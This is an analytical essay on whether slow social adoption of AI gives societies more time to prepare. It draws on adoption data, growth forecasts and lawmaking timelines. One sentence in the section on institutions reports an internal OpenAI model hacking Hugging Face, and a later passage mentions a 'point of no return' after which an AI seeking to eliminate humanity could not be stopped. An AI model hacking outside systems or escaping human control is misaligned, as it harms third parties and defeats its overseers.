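### Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI's effects to be as large as those of electricity or the internet, but to take decades. They divide the process into four stages, each with its own limit on speed. The examples and measures in this table come from slides for a talk by Narayanan under the same title.

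| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention: new methods and abilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation: products that use them | An AI code editor | Trials of how much the product helps | A system that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Adoption: individuals start using the products | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and some uses have to be safe first |
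| Adaptation: organisations and society change | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Business structures, laws and social norms |

A model can pass the bar exam, but legal work is different from answering exam questions. Someone has to turn the model into a product that finds the right documents and doesn't invent cases. Lawyers then have to learn when to trust it, and firms that charge by the hour may have to change their pricing.

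In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep advancing quickly. They write that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing new model should change anyone's confidence in this view. That is consistent with their argument, since most of the limits they describe lie outside the technology, but it means only evidence about how AI is used can show whether they are right.

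Some of their own evidence suggests that limits on adoption can disappear quickly. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, hardly anyone was using them. Use of these reasoning models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically, so people didn't need years to learn to choose for themselves. Adaptation may be harder to speed up this way. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the costs of not modernising it are enormous and well known.

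Narayanan also cites radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The profession is now on course to grow for decades, although Narayanan knows of no specific ability that explains why radiologists are still needed. He suggests that a job may be more than the tasks it contains.

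### Self-driving cars

Companies have to be especially careful with a new technology if its mistakes can kill people. Google began developing self-driving cars in 2009. In 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk promised that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, first offered the general public rides without a safety driver in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area, three years after Brin's date. The service spread slowly for several years but is now spreading much faster. Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas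 within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, its busiest month there, according to state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) raises the possibility of about 4 million rides a month nationally, but the figure is uncertain because Waymo does not publish the size of its fleets. That total would be about one ride a month for every 85 Americans. Nine years after Brin's date, many people in large cities can use a driverless taxi, but the cars still account for a tiny share of travel.

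Waymo's cars also drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, and they earn nothing on those miles. Better driving software would do little to fix this.

But self-driving cars are only partly an example of slow uptake. According to Prospect magazine's account of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, development took longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. For much of the delay, then, the technology wasn't good enough. Alexander estimates that regulation has delayed Waymo by about five years, which also leaves much of the wait to be explained by technical difficulty.

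The two causes are hard to separate, because a company can only find and fix rare failures by driving many miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of RAND calculated the distance needed. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car were exactly that dangerous, the chance of its driving $n$ miles without a death would be $e^{-rn}$, where $r$ is the death rate per mile. This chance falls to 5% at about 275 million miles, so a company would have to drive that far without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were no more dangerous than human drivers. With 100 test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour, this would take 12.5 years.

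A larger fleet would need less time, but nobody wants to put thousands of unproven cars on the road. The danger of testing unproven systems is also a strong reason to expect delays in medicine. Prospect describes AI systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis that often failed in real hospitals. The danger is a much weaker reason to expect delays in office work, because a company can try an AI system on a draft report, discard the result and try again the same afternoon.

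### How many people and firms use AI

AI has spread very quickly by the broadest measure, the number of people who have used it. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users two months after its release in November 2022, a record for a consumer app at the time. By August 2024, about 40% of US adults were using generative AI, and more than a billion people worldwide now use AI. Electricity spread much more slowly. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, published by Faster, Please!, reports that only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899, nearly two decades after the first power stations.

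Personal computers make a closer comparison. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), the source of the 40% figure, found that only about 20% of people were using PCs three years after the first mass-market model. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a PC was expensive, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. They think AI may have spread more slowly than PCs when measured by hours of use, because someone who had just spent a month's pay on a computer probably used it more than most people use a chatbot.

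Their objection is a good reason not to treat first use as a measure of economic change, but the speed of first use is still relevant. Hundreds of millions of people already had the phones and internet connections they needed to use AI, and they will still have them when better systems arrive.

Firms have been slower than individuals to adopt AI. About a quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year.

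These two figures are compatible because one measures the share of businesses that have adopted AI and the other measures the share of employees who use it. A bakery with three staff counts as much as a bank with 100,000 in the first figure, but not in the second. Some people also use AI at work though their employer hasn't adopted it. The business figure is therefore a poor guide to how many workers use AI, and the employee figure to how many companies have reorganised around it.

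### How much of the work AI does

Only 16% of the employees in Gallup's survey used AI every day, less than a third of those who used it at all. Daily use is a better measure of depth than first use, but someone who checks one email a day with AI still counts the same as a programmer who supervises several AI agents all day.

Working hours would be a better measure than the number of users, but the best-known estimate is more than two years old. According to Narayanan's slides, 40% of adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all US working hours, which would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The second range is 25% of the first, so the estimate assumes that AI makes people 25% more productive while they use it. If the same number of people used AI for 30% of all working hours and were 50% more productive during them, the gain would be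 about 15%.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an online reply to the essay, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's choice of measures. The most serious problem with this measure now is its age. In August 2024, people mostly used AI by asking a chatbot questions, and the agents that now write much of the code at leading AI companies had barely appeared. The figure is good evidence that use was shallow then, but weak evidence of how deep it is today.

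Effects on pay and working hours were also very small in the most careful early study. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that seemed especially exposed to AI, such as software development, accounting and journalism, and linked their answers to official records. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time on average. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

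Official records are more reliable than workers' impressions, so the study is strong evidence against a large early effect on Danish jobs. It can't show whether the work itself improved. A worker who saves time on a task may use it to do the task more carefully or take on another, and neither would change that month's pay. The surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, so they mostly cover chatbots rather than agents, as does the estimate of US working hours.

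McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) provides the best recent evidence that adaptation is slow. Only 37% of the companies surveyed reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that share had not grown, which is surprising given how fast AI was improving. Only a quarter of US businesses use AI at all, so the companies McKinsey surveyed are evidently not typical, and the share among all companies is probably lower.

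The question about profit also has limits. A company that gained a little and one that doubled its profit both count as reporting an effect, so the gains could have grown a lot without changing the 37%. If competing firms all use AI to cut their prices, customers can benefit while profits stay flat. And a company in the middle of a redesign would report no gain yet, as the J-curve predicts, but the survey figure does not distinguish it from a company whose AI projects had failed.

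Revenue, however, suggests that some people and companies use AI intensively, even if the typical user does not. Wiblin expects OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $200 billion by the end of 2026. Spread over a billion users, that would be about $200 each per year, not far below the $240 a year for a basic subscription at $20 a month. Many people use the free versions, so other customers would have to be paying far more than $200. An average over all workers or all firms can hide these heavy users.

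Customers who keep spending so much on AI must expect something in return. But sales measure what they pay, which may be much more or much less than what they gain, and some of the spending is on experiments. Manufacturers also bought electric motors quickly between 1899 and 1909, when electricity's share of factory power rose at least fivefold, but their productivity hardly grew any faster for another ten years.

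## Does slow social change lengthen the window?

American factories needed about forty years to gain much from electricity, and AI has so far changed most firms very little. Many people conclude that society has plenty of time before AI transforms it. History alone doesn't establish that. The conclusion needs an argument with three premises:

1. The transition to advanced AI requires people to use AI widely, and requires AI to learn from that use.
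2. Use spreads only as fast as institutions change.
3. AI will not make institutions change much faster.

If all three are true, the window is longer than technical forecasts suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept something close to each. They also think people should keep some of the limits on AI's spread. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction.

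The answer depends largely on what "the transition" means. If it means a transformed economy, it requires wide use by definition, because a technology that nobody uses can't transform an economy. Whether a company can build very capable AI without wide use is a factual question, and people who have thought hard about it disagree.

### Can AI improve without wide use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think invention depends on use, because the problems people run into with AI products guide the next round of research. *Lab vs. Life*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, illustrates this with two systems. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed three hours of training to become better than any human in history. Self-driving cars have taken about twenty years, because each version needed slow testing on real roads.

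Like driving, and unlike chess, many jobs may require AI to learn from experience in the real world. Firms keep some of their most valuable knowledge secret, and staff never write down much of what they know about how their workplace runs. If AI can learn these things only on the job, institutions that are slow to adopt it delay the invention of advanced AI as well as its spread.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a mid-2025 reply from the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, argues that the most important adopters are the AI companies themselves. Few rules restrict how these companies use their own models, and their staff are unusually good at using them. AI research can therefore speed up while hospitals and banks are still running trials, as METR has since found at Anthropic. AI also didn't need to be widely adopted by mathematicians before it could do important mathematics.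 In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, which took an average of three hours of computing per question, according to *AI #189* on thezvi.

But mathematics, like chess, gives quick feedback, while AI research only partly does. A computer can score a new model's predictions, but it can't tell whether a nurse would find the model useful on a night shift. *At a glance*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists an August 2026 essay with two case studies in which AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Naam estimates in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

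These are good reasons to doubt the earliest forecasts, but they aren't evidence of social inertia. If Naam is right, AI will improve more slowly because research is hard, and faster adoption by hospitals wouldn't necessarily speed up its progress.

The AI Futures Project also questions how much real-world experience AI needs. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, and some can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. Self-driving cars needed far more experience because AI learns less from each example than people do, a weakness companies can work on in their own laboratories. The comparison is a little unfair, because a teenager has already spent sixteen years watching how people and objects move, but an AI system can also learn a great deal from text, video and simulation before it starts a job.

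AI doesn't have to be widely used to learn a skill, even one it can only learn on the job. Suppose an AI system needs 10,000 hours of experience in some occupation. One copy working 40 hours a week would need almost five years, but a hundred copies that share what they learn would need only two and a half weeks. A hundred workplaces are a tiny part of any large economy.

Running more copies of an AI helps much less when results take a long time to appear. Nobody can tell in two and a half weeks whether a treatment prevents a relapse or whether a reorganisation has improved a company. The AI Futures Project points out that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, but most of them end before anyone knows whether the advice was good. The need for feedback is therefore a strong reason to expect delay in management, medicine and much of social science, but a weak one in coding and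 mathematics. AI research is probably closer to coding, although nobody has shown that this is true of its hardest parts.

### Replacing organisations instead of converting them

The evidence that AI use spreads slowly comes mostly from cautious institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 cases in which organisations used machine learning to predict how individuals would behave, for example whether a prisoner would reoffend. Most used decades-old statistical methods, and none used the designs behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason.

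The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Those doctors didn't have to wait for a hospital to buy a system, connect it to patient records and train the staff. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

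The two surveys probably counted different things, and both are too old to settle how doctors use AI now. They do show that individuals can start using AI before their institutions have changed. But a hospital still needs the same number of doctors when they privately check their treatment plans with a chatbot, so this kind of use can become very common without changing the hospital much.

The writer Gwern Branwen raises a more fundamental objection, which is that old organisations may never have to adopt AI, because someone else can replace them. He distinguishes technology that helps workers from technology that replaces them. Illustrators have spent decades learning Photoshop, and they become more productive only as fast as they learn. A customer who can get the picture from an AI system doesn't have to wait for an illustrator to learn anything.

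Branwen himself had been asking artists about prices for decorative initial letters for his website, expecting to pay thousands of dollars and wait months. When image generators became good enough, he stopped looking for an artist that same night. He later made ten letters for a Halloween design, though he could never have justified paying a person for work that visitors would see for only a few hours a year.

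A company that starts out with AI doing most of the work has no old procedures to rewrite. If such newcomers had 1% of a market, they would have more than half of it within six years if their share doubled every year, or in about 17 years if it doubled every three. Replacement can still take a long time, but its speed depends on how fast newcomers grow rather than how fast old firms change their procedures.

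Once its owner had paid for it, a steam-powered factory could stay open as long as its prices covered its running costs. An accountancy firm has much less of this protection, since most of its costs are monthly wages. If newcomers using AI charge too little for the firm to cover those wages, it can't survive on past investments for long. Replacement should therefore be faster in offices than it was in factories.

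AI adoption will be slower where newcomers need permission or have to build something. Branwen could replace an illustrator overnight because nobody needs a licence to draw a letter, and a bad one does no harm. A new clinic needs licensed doctors, and a new bank needs a regulator's approval. When an AI system makes a costly mistake, courts and insurers want a person or company to hold responsible. A company opening a factory has to buy land and machines and get connected to the power grid. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially if companies have to build robots and refit factories, but doesn't consider them insurmountable.

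Licensing can also keep AI in an assisting role where it might otherwise replace professionals. If the law allows only qualified lawyers to represent clients in court, a new firm has to employ some, even if they do little of the preparation. Narayanan and Kapoor add that faster work may not make legal services much more useful, because each side in a dispute can use AI to produce more arguments and documents, which the other side then has to answer.

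Branwen's objection is therefore strong for unlicensed office work but much weaker for medicine, banking and construction. Because an economy contains all of these, any single figure for the speed of adoption is doubtful.

### How much AI could speed up its own adoption

Unlike past technologies, AI can help people install it. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, but an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's old records, draft the documents a regulator asks for and answer the staff's questions at any hour. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI might also adapt itself to a job, so firms would not have to redesign the job around it.

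Competition could then put pressure on everyone else. The same post mentions startups, countries with little regulation and companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws. If these competitors do well, more careful rivals have to follow or lose customers. The AI Futures Project goes further and expects superintelligent AI to help persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI lie outside the technology, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They also find that AI often takes over parts of a job that weren't slowing it down, because earlier software has already sped up the parts that were easy to speed up.

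Both sides are partly right. When a hospital takes two years to introduce a new system, much of that time may go on comparing products, filling in forms and fixing software, and AI can do a lot of this work. But other steps have to wait for people or physical events. Legislators have to agree on a bill before the law changes, builders have to finish the building, and patients have to take a drug for months before doctors know whether it works.

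Simple arithmetic shows how much these waits matter. Suppose adoption would normally take $T_0$ years, AI makes most of the process $s$ times as fast, and a share $w$ of the original time is waiting that AI can't shorten. The new total is

$$T = T_0\left(\frac{1-w}{s}+w\right)$$

If the process would normally take 30 years and AI makes 80% of it ten times as fast, that part shrinks from 24 years to 2.4. The other 20% still takes six years, so the total is 8.4 years. If AI did its part instantly, the total would still be six years.

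| Share of the 30 years that AI can't shorten | Total if AI doubles the speed of the rest | Total if AI makes the rest ten times as fast | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.8 years | 4.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 20% | 18 years | 8.4 years | 6 years |
| 50% | 22.5 years | 16.5 years | 15 years |
| 80% | 27 years | 24.6 years | 24 years |

Both people who expect rapid change and people who expect slow change can cite the 8.4-year case, because more than 70% of the delay disappears but most of what remains is waiting. In that case, making AI infinitely fast would save another 2.4 years, while cutting waiting from 20% to 10% of the original delay would save 2.7. Rules and building times matter more than further improvements in AI once it is fairly good at helping with adoption.

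The 20% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real share for the economy as a whole. The share can also change, since a regulator afraid of falling behind might give provisional approval, and a serious accident might lead to years of new restrictions. The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another. If two three-year waits can run at the same time, the minimum in the main example drops from six years to three.

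The formula also assumes that AI can help from the start. If the first five years pass at the old speed and AI speeds up only the remaining 25, the total is 12 years. This may be more realistic, since most organisations began adopting AI before it could do much of the work for them.

Economists have studied the same problem in growth models, and *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several. In a 2017 model by Aghion and colleagues, AI can take over both production and research, but the parts of the economy that are hardest to improve still limit growth. Later work by Jones applies this idea to research, so bottlenecks could also slow progress inside an AI company, no matter how quickly its staff adopt new AI models.

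A bottleneck limits the total gain, but the gain can still be very large. Suppose an economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, and AI makes 80% of the work ten times cheaper. The economy can then produce about 3.6 times as much with the same resources. Even if that 80% became free, output could rise only fivefold. Spread over 30 years, a 3.6-fold gain adds about 4 percentage points to annual growth. Spread over 8.4 years, it adds about 16 percentage points. The same technology could therefore lead to a strong economic boom or to unprecedented growth, depending on how long adoption takes.

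### What the two camps agree on

At a two-day workshop in July 2025, people from both groups looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November, Asterisk published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, by writers including Kokotajlo and Lifland from one side and Narayanan and Kapoor from the other.

Their main agreement concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that learns, adapts, works alone and cooperates at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything faster and more cheaply. They all expect AI to behave roughly like a normal technology before strong AGI exists. When AI takes over one task, people move to others, and whatever AI can't yet do holds back the rest. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be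 normal at all. Such a system would be better than people at moving to new tasks, so people could no longer adjust in this way.

This narrows the dispute mainly to how strong AGI could come about. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company can build it in a laboratory, for instance by making language models larger. They expect it to require long interaction with the real world, and they think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. Three *AI 2027* authors had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI when the joint essay came out.

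Some of the predictions the authors shared now look doubtful. They all thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast for much the same kind of AI is earlier than that. They also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts as science, OpenAI's October results have already proved this wrong. They expected partial automation to speed up research only moderately, so the doubling of Anthropic's pace is also surprising on their view.

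Other parts have held up better. None of them would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They expected AI to pass most existing tests within a few years while still making strange mistakes in everyday work. That fits what happened in 2026, when AI solved famous problems in mathematics but struggled to run a café.

In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defends the framework as the right way to think about AI's effects unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. He and Kapoor had already admitted in their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if that happens. He now takes the possibility seriously, but doesn't think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

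That last claim could be true even if he is wrong about the way strong AGI will develop. A company might build strong AGI in secret in 2028, and most people would still have jobs the next day. How long they kept those jobs would depend on replacement, licensing and the delays that AI can't shorten.

### What economists expect if AI progresses rapidly

Most forecasts of economic growth combine a guess about how good AI will become with a guess about how people will use it. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues separated the two in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the US economy. Participants gave an overall forecast and then one for each of three scenarios.

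In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030. It compresses years of research into months or days, outperforms every freelance software engineer and can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person. Karger and colleagues told participants that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties might delay its use. The growth participants expect in the rapid scenario therefore partly reflects how much delay they expect.

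| Group | Median growth forecast for 2045–2049 | Median if AI progress is rapid | Typical 80% range if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% a year | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. If it happened, they expected the American economy to be 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast. They also expected the share of adults who are working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55%. Their most common reason for expecting such modest growth was slow and uneven diffusion, and many cited electricity, cars and personal computers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same study, adds that some mentioned how long power plants and data centres take to build.

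Slow adoption alone can hardly explain 3.5%. The years 2045 to 2049 are 15 to 19 years after AI arrives in the rapid scenario. If adoption took about 20 years and the final gain were large, growth should be very high in those years, because much of the economy would be switching to AI. So the economists must expect adoption to take far longer than 20 years, or AI to add fairly little even when everybody uses it. In the fixed-proportions model above, an economy would gain 25% if AI did a fifth of all work at no cost and left the rest unchanged. That seems low for AI that is better than people at most tasks.

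The economists may also have kept their forecasts too close to past trends. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that the researchers suggest this themselves, because the survey displayed historical data prominently. The sample is also a problem, since only 147 of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted finished the survey, which took about eight hours. The researchers gave more weight to underrepresented kinds of economists, but weighting can't correct for every difference between people who would and wouldn't finish such a long survey.

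News since February may have made the rapid scenario more likely than 14%, but it matters less for the 3.5% forecast, which already assumes that the scenario happens. Moll and Imas (2026) wrote *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* in September, after seeing much of that news. They think an explosion in AI's abilities has already begun, but they still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline is 4–5% growth, which they call massive.

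*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, gives much higher figures. It uses a model to describe three possible paths to 2030. In the most modest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the most extreme, the economy is growing by 15% a year by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. These scenarios illustrate what the model implies and are not predictions.

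The extreme scenario assumes that by 2030 AI *performs* almost half of today's cognitive work, while Karger's rapid scenario requires only that AI *could* do the work. This explains a good part of the difference between 15% and 3.5%, though the two exercises also cover different years and use different methods. Choosing between them requires judging how quickly firms will hand over work to AI that can already do it.

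Experts may disagree more about that question than about the speed of AI progress. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement in their survey was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that forecasters broadly agree about the economics and disagree about whether such AI will arrive. If Karger and colleagues are right, experts will still disagree about the effect of slow social change even after they agree on what AI can do.

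### How much inertia delays each end point

Social inertia clearly lengthens the window before AI transforms the economy. Suppose AI capable of most work exists at the end of 2027. Adoption would finish in 2036 if it took 8.4 years, and in 2057 if it took the full 30. If the AI arrives at the end of 2040 instead, the dates are 2049 and 2070.

Slow adoption therefore matters most to people who expect capable AI soon. If capable AI arrives at the end of 2027, even the shorter adoption period makes up almost nine tenths of the time until adoption is complete, compared with a little over a third if it arrives at the end of 2040. The completion dates are probably somewhat late, since firms are already adopting AI and won't have to start again when a better model comes out. Large effects on jobs or growth could also appear well before the last firms adopt it.

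The effect on deployment, meaning wide use, varies much more. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that companies can now release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people at once, but stress that access is different from use. A programmer can start using a better model the day it comes out, while a hospital that wants the same model to prescribe drugs may have to wait years for approval. Inertia might add months to a forecast of wide use in software and a decade to one about medicine, so a single estimate of the delay to deployment would be misleading for both.

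Slow social change affects AI capability mostly indirectly. Developers need permits and grid connections for their data centres, and customers to help pay for them. If firms adopted AI so slowly that revenue stopped growing, investment would probably fall and progress would slow. But AI companies' revenue is still growing very fast, even though most firms use AI only lightly. Slow adoption would delay capability much more if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that strong AGI needs long experience of the real world. Neither side has yet shown whether it does.

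A superhuman AI researcher needs less of that experience than AI that can do every job, because it works mostly on computers inside one company. The slowness of courts, schools and hospitals is therefore almost no reason to move a 2027 forecast for it to a later date. Doubts about whether AI can do the hardest parts of research, or whether developers will have enough chips, are much better reasons.

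## Institutions also need time to prepare

Slow adoption gives society more time before AI changes jobs and growth. But the parliaments, ministries and schools that have to respond are slow too. They can delay a decision for the length of the window minus their lead time, which runs from deciding to respond to having the response in place. If a harm is eight years away and the response takes five, the institution can wait up to three years before deciding. If the response takes ten, it will arrive two years after the harm begins, even if the institution decides today.

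Social inertia can lengthen both the window and the lead time, and whether the extra time helps depends on when the harm begins. Suppose a capability is five years away and will take another five to spread, while a law to deal with it takes three. If the harm comes only with wide use, the window is ten years and the lead time three, so legislators have seven years to spare. If a slower society adds eight years to both the spread and the law, the window becomes 18 years and the lead time 11, which still leaves seven years because both grew by the same amount.

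If the harm begins as soon as the capability exists, legislators in the faster society pass the law two years before it begins. Those in the slower society pass it six years after, because inertia has delayed the law but not the harm.

AI could enable a biological attack without being widely used, whereas mass unemployment would require wide use. As Sarma and colleagues write, a model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, even before it goes on sale. Some harms don't require a release. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* mentions an internal OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

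Even when a harm requires wide use of AI, slow adoption may not make up for slow responses, because the slow adopters and the slow responders are often different institutions. AI spreads slowly in medicine partly because regulators already check new treatments, so some of the response is in place. A firm can start using AI for office work in a day, but Sarma and colleagues expect governments to need years to fund better unemployment insurance and expand retraining. People in unlicensed office jobs could therefore lose their work well before that help is ready.

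### The chance of being too late

Nobody knows how long the window is, so an institution can only estimate the chance that its response will come too late. It can make a rough estimate from Scott Alexander's forecast for AGI (25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045) by assuming that each date means the end of the year and that the probability is spread evenly between dates.

A response that begins in December 2026 and takes five years will be ready at the end of 2031. If the chance that AGI has already arrived rises evenly from 25% at the end of 2027 to 50% at the end of 2034, it will be about 39% when the response is ready. A response that takes ten years will be ready at the end of 2036, when the chance is about 55%.

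Some responses aren't needed until AI does half of all knowledge-work jobs. The last column below adds Alexander's diffusion gap (a 25% chance of under three years, 50% of under ten), on the assumption that the gap's length does not depend on when AGI arrives.

| Time the response takes | Chance that AGI exists first | Chance that AI does half of knowledge-work jobs first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 29% | 3% |
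| 5 years | 39% | 10% |
| 10 years | 55% | 21% |

With slow diffusion, the risk that a five-year response comes too late falls from 39% to 10%. But if the same inertia stretches the response to ten years, the risk rises to 21%, and a response needed by the time AGI arrives becomes more likely than not to be late.

In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives the same odds for the time between AGI and a "point of no return", after which people could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. The last column is therefore also a rough estimate of the chance that safeguards against such an AI would come too late.

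In this calculation, each year's delay in starting a five-year response adds about 3.6 percentage points to the chance that AGI arrives before the response is ready. Starting a year earlier is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than about 3.6% of the damage that a timely response would prevent. For a ten-year response, a year's delay adds only 2.3 points, because the response is already likely to be late.

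Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, argues that the deadline for preventing a catastrophe should be the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, not the median date. In January he thought the 10% date fell within 2026, and he wanted a global treaty banning superintelligent AI before then. He is right that the median is a reckless deadline when the stakes are this high. But the 10% date can be too soon for any serious response, and a response completed just after it still has almost a 90% chance of being ready before AGI. Weighing the burdens of starting a response against the damage it would avoid is a better guide than either percentage.

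### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act became law in 2024. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. It can evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, 2026). Getting from proposal to enforcement took five years and three months. If a law proposed today took as long, there would be about a 40% chance, on Alexander's dates, that AGI would arrive before the law could be enforced.

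The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, and ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal. The enforcement powers came only three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that already having an imperfect bill under discussion saved time. The gap in the original proposal also suggests that people who draft laws early may miss the technology that turns out to matter most.

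California moved much faster with SB 53. A state senator introduced the bill in January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and that it protects whistleblowers. Unlike the EU's rules, SB 53 doesn't let officials keep a model off the market. The same senator had introduced a stronger bill in February 2024, which the governor vetoed. Counting from that bill, the process took nearly two years.

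To apply a law, governments must also find staff who understand AI systems well enough to test them. Sarma and colleagues note that research programmes take years to mature. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) thinks that a mature understanding of AI's risks could easily take decades.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade while human institutions speed up much less. Countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty 23 years after the first atomic bombs. If technology had advanced ten times faster, diplomats would have had a little over two years to reach the same agreement. At that pace, a law that took as long as the AI Act would come into force after half a century's worth of progress.

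Their worry depends on a tenfold acceleration that lasts for years and extends well beyond software. The doubling that METR measured at Anthropic falls far short of that. But even with a lasting doubling, a five-year law would have to cover ten years' worth of change.

### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson, who doesn't expect human-level AI until about 2150, thinks most preparation is premature. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that people will later know much more, including how AI systems work, how they fit into the economy and on what terms people buy them. He thinks useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs. He also argues that resources spent now have other uses, and that anyone who saves them will have more to spend when the problem is clearer.

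Hanson asks his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. Those people could hardly have done anything useful. He thinks it makes sense to build a research field only shortly before somebody needs it.

He also worries that if many people warn about AI long before it is dangerous, the public may learn to treat the warnings as scaremongering and ignore them when they are right. This is a better argument against dramatic public warnings than against quietly training people to test AI systems.

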